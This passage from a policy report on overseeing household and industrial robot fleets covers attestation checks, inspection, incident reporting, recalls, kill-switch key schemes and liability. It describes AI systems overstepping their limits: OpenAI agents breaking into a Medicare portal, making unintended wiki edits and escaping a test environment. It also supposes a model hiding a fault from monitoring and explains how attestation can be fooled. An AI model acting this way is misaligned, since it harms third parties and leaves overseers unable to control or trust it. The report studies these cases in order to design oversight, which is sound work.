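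If each answer is 2 kilobytes, half a million robots answering daily would produce only a gigabyte of data a day. Inspectors don't have to travel, and they find out within a day if a robot runs an undeclared version or stops answering.

A correct answer to an attestation check shows that the robot loaded the approved file, but not that the file is safe, which the safety case must still establish. The check may also miss changes that an intruder makes to the program in memory after the robot has started. If a model in a data centre directs the robot, the robot can run exactly the approved software while following instructions from a model nobody has examined. The data centre would then need its own attestation, which some AI chips support.

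The most serious weakness is that an integrated firm may design the security chip, install the keys and own the machines. It could keep copies of the keys and use them to produce valid answers from a computer in an office. Outsiders may be able to do this too. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from current Intel server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access to the machines, which a firm always has to its own robots.

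Attestation and sampling can support each other. Each robot could carry a security chip from an outside supplier, and the overseer could record the chip's public key as the robot leaves the production line. Inspectors would then open about 300 robots a year to confirm that the registered chip is present and that the software it reports matches the software in storage. These inspections would give some reason to trust the chips, and the chips' daily reports would cover the time between inspections.

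Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest that robots should accept new software only when plugged into an authorised charging station. An overseer could use the stations to keep an independent record of each new version. This helps less if the firm also runs the stations, in which case the record would have to go directly to someone outside the firm.

### Secrets, cost, capture and scale

Firms will object that inspectors could leak trade secrets, and inspectors do sometimes leave for competitors. Managed access removes much of this risk, and barring inspectors from joining a rival for a year or two after they leave would remove more. SpaceX's data centres also hold secrets belonging to Anthropic, which is both a tenant and a competitor. Inspectors would need to examine Anthropic's records separately and keep them from SpaceX, which could otherwise use a safety inspection to spy on its customer.

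Cost is a weaker objection for large firms. Twenty inspectors at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 0.1% of the $6 billion that the integrated firm spends on AI. The same team would cost 4% of the $150 million that the robot maker from the earlier comparison spends. A company of that size could reasonably have attestation and occasional visits instead of resident inspectors.

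Capture, in which inspectors come to share the interests of the firm they inspect, is harder to prevent. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also require them to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow.

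Concern for a company's costs can weaken government inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although the plant had resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had let the plant keep running largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The commission limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, which helps keep inspectors from becoming too friendly with plant staff. That limit would not have helped at Davis-Besse, because concern about the owner's costs influenced the agency's decision.

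ARI proposes a better safeguard. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If a sound market of private verifiers developed, two examiners would eventually cover each risk area, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The government would settle any disagreement between them. Copying this for robots would be expensive, but it could start with the signing keys, because having two examiners independently read the same log would cost very little.

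The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a respectable argument for using private verifiers sooner. It contends that the tests for advanced models do not exist yet and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to invent them. The best independent work now comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The argument is more persuasive for frontier models than for robots, since engineers already know how to measure a robot's grip or audit a key.

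Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them, and that audits and inspections might be difficult to scale. Workplace inspection already has this problem. OSHA and its state partners have had roughly 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces, or about one for every 4,300. Even if robots spread to only a small share of those workplaces, inspectors would never visit most of the sites with robots.

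Sampling partly addresses this, because a fleet fifty times larger needs hardly any more checks. But the checks are harder to carry out when the robots are in 500,000 homes, and residents of the chosen homes may refuse. Sampling also finds altered robots only if they are registered. RAND is partly concerned with people who deliberately build forbidden machines, who will not register them.

A regulator with few staff should therefore begin where one visit covers the most robots. An afternoon inspecting the signing keys covers all 12,000 humanoids, while a day in a warehouse covers only those that work there. The regulator can then visit mainly warehouses with complaints, unusual numbers of emergency stops, or no reported injuries in a year when similar sites had several.

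## Handling incidents, updates and fleet-wide stops

Inspections will miss some faults, so an overseer also needs a plan for when a missed fault injures somebody. The firm then has to report the injury, preserve the evidence and decide whether to stop its other robots. American rules for self-driving cars already cover much of this, but they do not apply to a robot in a kitchen.

### Thirty days after a faulty update

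Suppose an integrated firm sends a new control model to about 40,000 household robots on Monday 1 March 2027, with about 25,000 in the United States and 15,000 in the EU. The update tightens the robots' grip because they had been dropping glasses. That evening, a robot in Sacramento takes a glass from a woman and breaks two of her fingers, and the rest of the fleet is running the same software.

If each robot works four hours a day and a faulty update causes 100 injuries per million hours of operation, the rate assumed earlier, the fleet will injure about 16 people a day until the firm acts. The figures in the table are for a firm that acts slowly.

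| Day | What happens | Who must be told | Evidence to keep | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot breaks the woman's fingers | Nobody outside the firm yet | The robot, its safety clip and logs, the old and new software | Anyone in the home for that robot, the firm for all of them |
| 1 | Her complaint reaches the firm | The CPSC, within 24 hours if the facts are reportable | Test results, release approvals, staff messages | The firm |
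| 3 | A robot in Munich breaks a man's wrist | The German market surveillance authority, without undue delay | The same records for the second robot, and all similar complaints | The firm or the German authority |
| 9 | Engineers trace the fault to code written by the firm's frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services by day 24, but only for a "critical safety incident" | The model's instructions, output and logs, and the code reviews | The firm, the German authority, or an American court if the CPSC sues |
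| 16 | The time allowed for investigating has run out | The CPSC, at the latest | The reasons for the delay | As on day 9 |
| 30 | A corrected version is ready | Owners and both authorities | Test results, and a list of robots that still have the fault | As on day 9 |

The American deadline depends on how sure the firm is. According to the CPSC, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that a defect could create a substantial risk of injury, even if nobody has reported any harm. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. If this firm took the full ten working days and left its robots running, they would injure about 250 people before the report was due. In practice, it could hardly claim to be unsure after the second broken bone. The CPSC generally keeps such reports confidential, so other owners might not learn about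 the defect from them.

To get the robots switched off, the CPSC usually negotiates a recall with the firm. If the firm refuses, the agency has to hold a hearing or go to court. European authorities can order a recall themselves, in urgent cases before hearing the firm. EU law requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities as soon as it has reason to believe its product is dangerous, so the firm might have to report in Europe before anyone there got hurt. If an intruder had altered the grip, a separate EU cybersecurity law would require an early warning within 24 hours.

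The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law probably does not cover the broken fingers, because the robot's control model is too small to be a frontier model, and an ordinary bug in code from a frontier model is hardly a "loss of control". The law might apply if the frontier model had hidden the fault to get around the firm's monitoring. The firm would then need to understand the model's behaviour to know whether it had to report the incident.

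The duty would be much clearer for a self-driving car. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, and the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The five days start when the company receives an allegation of such a crash, even if it hasn't verified it. NHTSA publishes most of the information, and penalties for a related series of violations can reach about $139 million. But the order covers only vehicles made primarily for public roads.

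Injuries caused by robots in workplaces come under another set of reporting deadlines. American employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. An employer would record two broken fingers that did not require admission in its injury log, but would not have to report them to OSHA.

Extending the vehicle rules to robots might not add much work. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the order takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, about the work of ten full-time employees. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra burden. But Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. That definition suits robots better, because a gripper can automatically record every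 excessive squeeze and the firm could send a monthly count.

### What Cruise left out

A deadline for reporting an accident does little good if the report omits the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

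The order in force at the time required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Cruise filed both without mentioning the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to show the regulators a video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody explained what the missing part showed.

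California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped its whole driverless fleet and recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later paid penalties of $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

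The suspension of Cruise's permits hurt the company far more than the fines did, and it took effect immediately. No American agency issues permits for household robots, so none could stop a fleet by suspending them. Legislators could allow firms to send updates to their robots only if they report incidents honestly. The reporting form should also require firms to describe what the robot did until it came to rest and to submit the original recording.

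### Checking whether a recall worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was an over-the-air update with more warnings and checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. The agency was concerned that updated cars had been in 20 crashes, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

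The twenty crashes show why an overseer should not close a case just because the new software has reached the machines. They do not prove that the recall failed, since there might have been more without it. In the invented incident, the firm should compare grip readings from before and after the correction, and renew the safety case for the new version. If 98% of the robots had the correction by day 30, about 800 would still have the dangerous grip. The firm could keep those robots from handing things to people.

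### Delays in telling the authorities

News of an AI incident can take months to reach a government. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after documenting it.

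The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the agent accessed no personal information, but that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. An inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government had no fast route for such a message. A firm with robots in several countries should have a contact in each government who can be reached at night.

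OpenAI was also slow to disclose some incidents because it was unsure how to classify them. Its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this because the case was similar to others it had shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the edits as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It had used its security procedure when models escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

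On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains a voluntary disclosure process and six reports of misbehaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events. A duty to report robot injuries should avoid this problem by depending on what the robot did. Two broken fingers should be reported whether the cause was a bug, an intruder or a misaligned model.

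### Controlling updates

The firm in the example could have prevented most of the injuries by sending the update to 1% of its robots first. In three days, those 400 robots would work 4,800 hours and probably injure nobody, so the firm could not rely on complaints to reveal the problem. But if the grippers recorded 50 excessive squeezes for every injury, the firm could expect to see about 24 in that time and withdraw the update before sending it to 10% of the fleet.

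Releasing an update in stages can limit the damage if it is faulty. In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Windows customers without staging the release. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. A robot should therefore store its previous software and be able to return to it without a network connection.

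A regulator could also require approval before major changes, such as a stronger grip or permission to carry boiling water. European vehicle authorities already approve a carmaker's process for managing updates, and must consent to changes that affect a car's original approval. The FDA, the American medical device regulator, can approve a plan for future changes to a device's AI, so the manufacturer does not need a new decision for each one. The FDA's method better suits a fleet that gets a new control model every two weeks.

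The main objection to requiring approval for updates is that it delays repairs. If approval of a corrected grip took 30 days and the robots kept working, they would injure about 480 more people. Exempting every repair would also let the firm add new abilities without approval. A narrower exemption could let the firm restore a previously approved version, or reduce the robots' speed and force, without asking first.

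Vermeer and colleagues propose updating robots through wired charging stations, which would prevent software changes in the middle of a task and make it harder for an intruder to install malicious code. The stations would not have helped much on 1 March, because the faulty update came from the manufacturer and most household robots charge every night. They would be more useful if they also delayed ordinary updates for most of the fleet until the first robots had run them for several days.

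### A switch that can stop every robot

After the first injury, the firm should at least stop its robots from handing objects to people. Stopping the robots completely could cause new accidents. If one robot in 1,000 is helping somebody out of bed or carrying hot food, a sudden halt would put about 40 people at risk. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and wait for repair. A robot holding a pan in a kitchen, for example, would put it down before sitting down.

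Central control can also fail when many machines need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo robotaxis sent requests for remote staff to confirm how to cross junctions with dead traffic lights. The requests backed up, and waiting cars blocked streets. A robot should therefore be able to shut down safely even if remote staff don't respond.

Anyone who controls the switch can disable the entire fleet. A thief could demand a ransom, and a chief executive or a government could use it to punish opponents. Vermeer and colleagues would ban most wireless reception but keep an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers, which would become an obvious target. The firm can limit the damage by using a separate key that can only stop robots, so that a thief who had it could paralyse the fleet but not order it to attack anyone.

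Dividing the authority offers more protection. Suppose each keyholder is reachable within an hour 95% of the time, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any particular key:

| Arrangement | Chance that the keyholders can stop the fleet within an hour | Yearly chance that a thief can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 95% | 1% |
| Two keys, both needed | 90% | 0.01% |
| Three keys, any two needed | 99% | 0.03% |
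| Three keys, any one enough | 99.99% | 3% |

Requiring two of three keys to stop the fleet is a good compromise, but only if the keyholders are independent of one another. If two of them work for the firm, its chief executive could pressure both. The firm, the regulator and an independent safety body could hold one key each. The regulator then could not act alone against a company it disliked, but it could stop the fleet with the safety body's agreement if the firm refused.

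Even this may be too slow when robots are injuring 16 people a day. The firm could be allowed to stop its fleet on its own for 24 hours, and a second keyholder would have to agree to any extension. Restarting should always require two keyholders, because restarting a dangerous fleet is usually a worse mistake than keeping a safe one stopped. For robots that provide essential care, the firm would also need to arrange human help before a long stop.

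Local override protects people when the network or the keyholders fail. Anyone in a home should be able to stop the robot there, and no remote command should prevent them. It is harder to decide whether an owner may overrule a remote stop. Someone who cannot get out of bed without the robot has a strong reason to overrule one, but if 1% of owners did so, 400 robots with a dangerous grip would be back in use. A reasonable limit would let owners restart the robot only at low speed and force, and only for functions the fault does not affect.

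### Who pays

The man in Munich would have clearer rights than the woman in Sacramento. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, including a defect caused by an update under its control or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.

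If the man's robot went on sale before that date, the old directive would normally apply. It focused on the product's condition when the manufacturer first put it on the market, which makes a later update harder to challenge. Two people with the same injury from the same update could therefore have different rights, unless the update changed the older robot so substantially that the law treated it as new.

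The woman would have to rely mainly on California law on negligence and defective products. Recent American verdicts on driver assistance show how unpredictable such cases can be. In 2023, Tesla won two California trials over crashes that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a 2019 crash that killed a woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

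Household robot makers would find it harder than carmakers to blame the user, because a person who hands a robot a glass has no duty to supervise its fingers comparable to a driver's duty to watch the road. Compensating 250 people at an average of $50,000 would cost $12.5 million, or about $310 per robot in the fleet. A large integrated firm could easily pay that, but a start-up might need insurance to survive it.

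When one firm builds both the AI and the robot, it is easier to know whom to sue, because the firm has no outside supplier to blame. MLex (2026) describes responsibility for robots as divided among AI developers, manufacturers, chip suppliers and operators, and says software updates make the division harder to trace. In an example from Perlo and colleagues, an autonomous robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ, and it is unclear who should compensate the patient.

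But the new EU directive reduces this advantage, because an injured person can claim full compensation from either the robot's manufacturer or the maker of a defective component. Integration can also make it harder to prove what went wrong. A supplier facing blame has a reason to produce records that implicate somebody else, whereas an integrated firm may hold every record. In the Miami case, Tesla said it could not find important crash data, which an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data.

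If a Tesla robot injured someone while using Grok, the victim might have to pursue two companies that defend themselves separately, even though they have the same chief executive. A firm could also place its robots in a subsidiary with too little money to pay injury claims. Legislators could prevent this by requiring insurance for the fleet or making the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

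Britain's law on self-driving cars is a useful model for both integrated firms and supplier chains. The insurer compensates the victim, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. Under a similar rule for robots, the woman could be paid without first proving which piece of software tightened the grip. The insurer would still need evidence, so the firm should have to send the safety clip, logs and software versions to an outside custodian within a day of learning of a serious injury.
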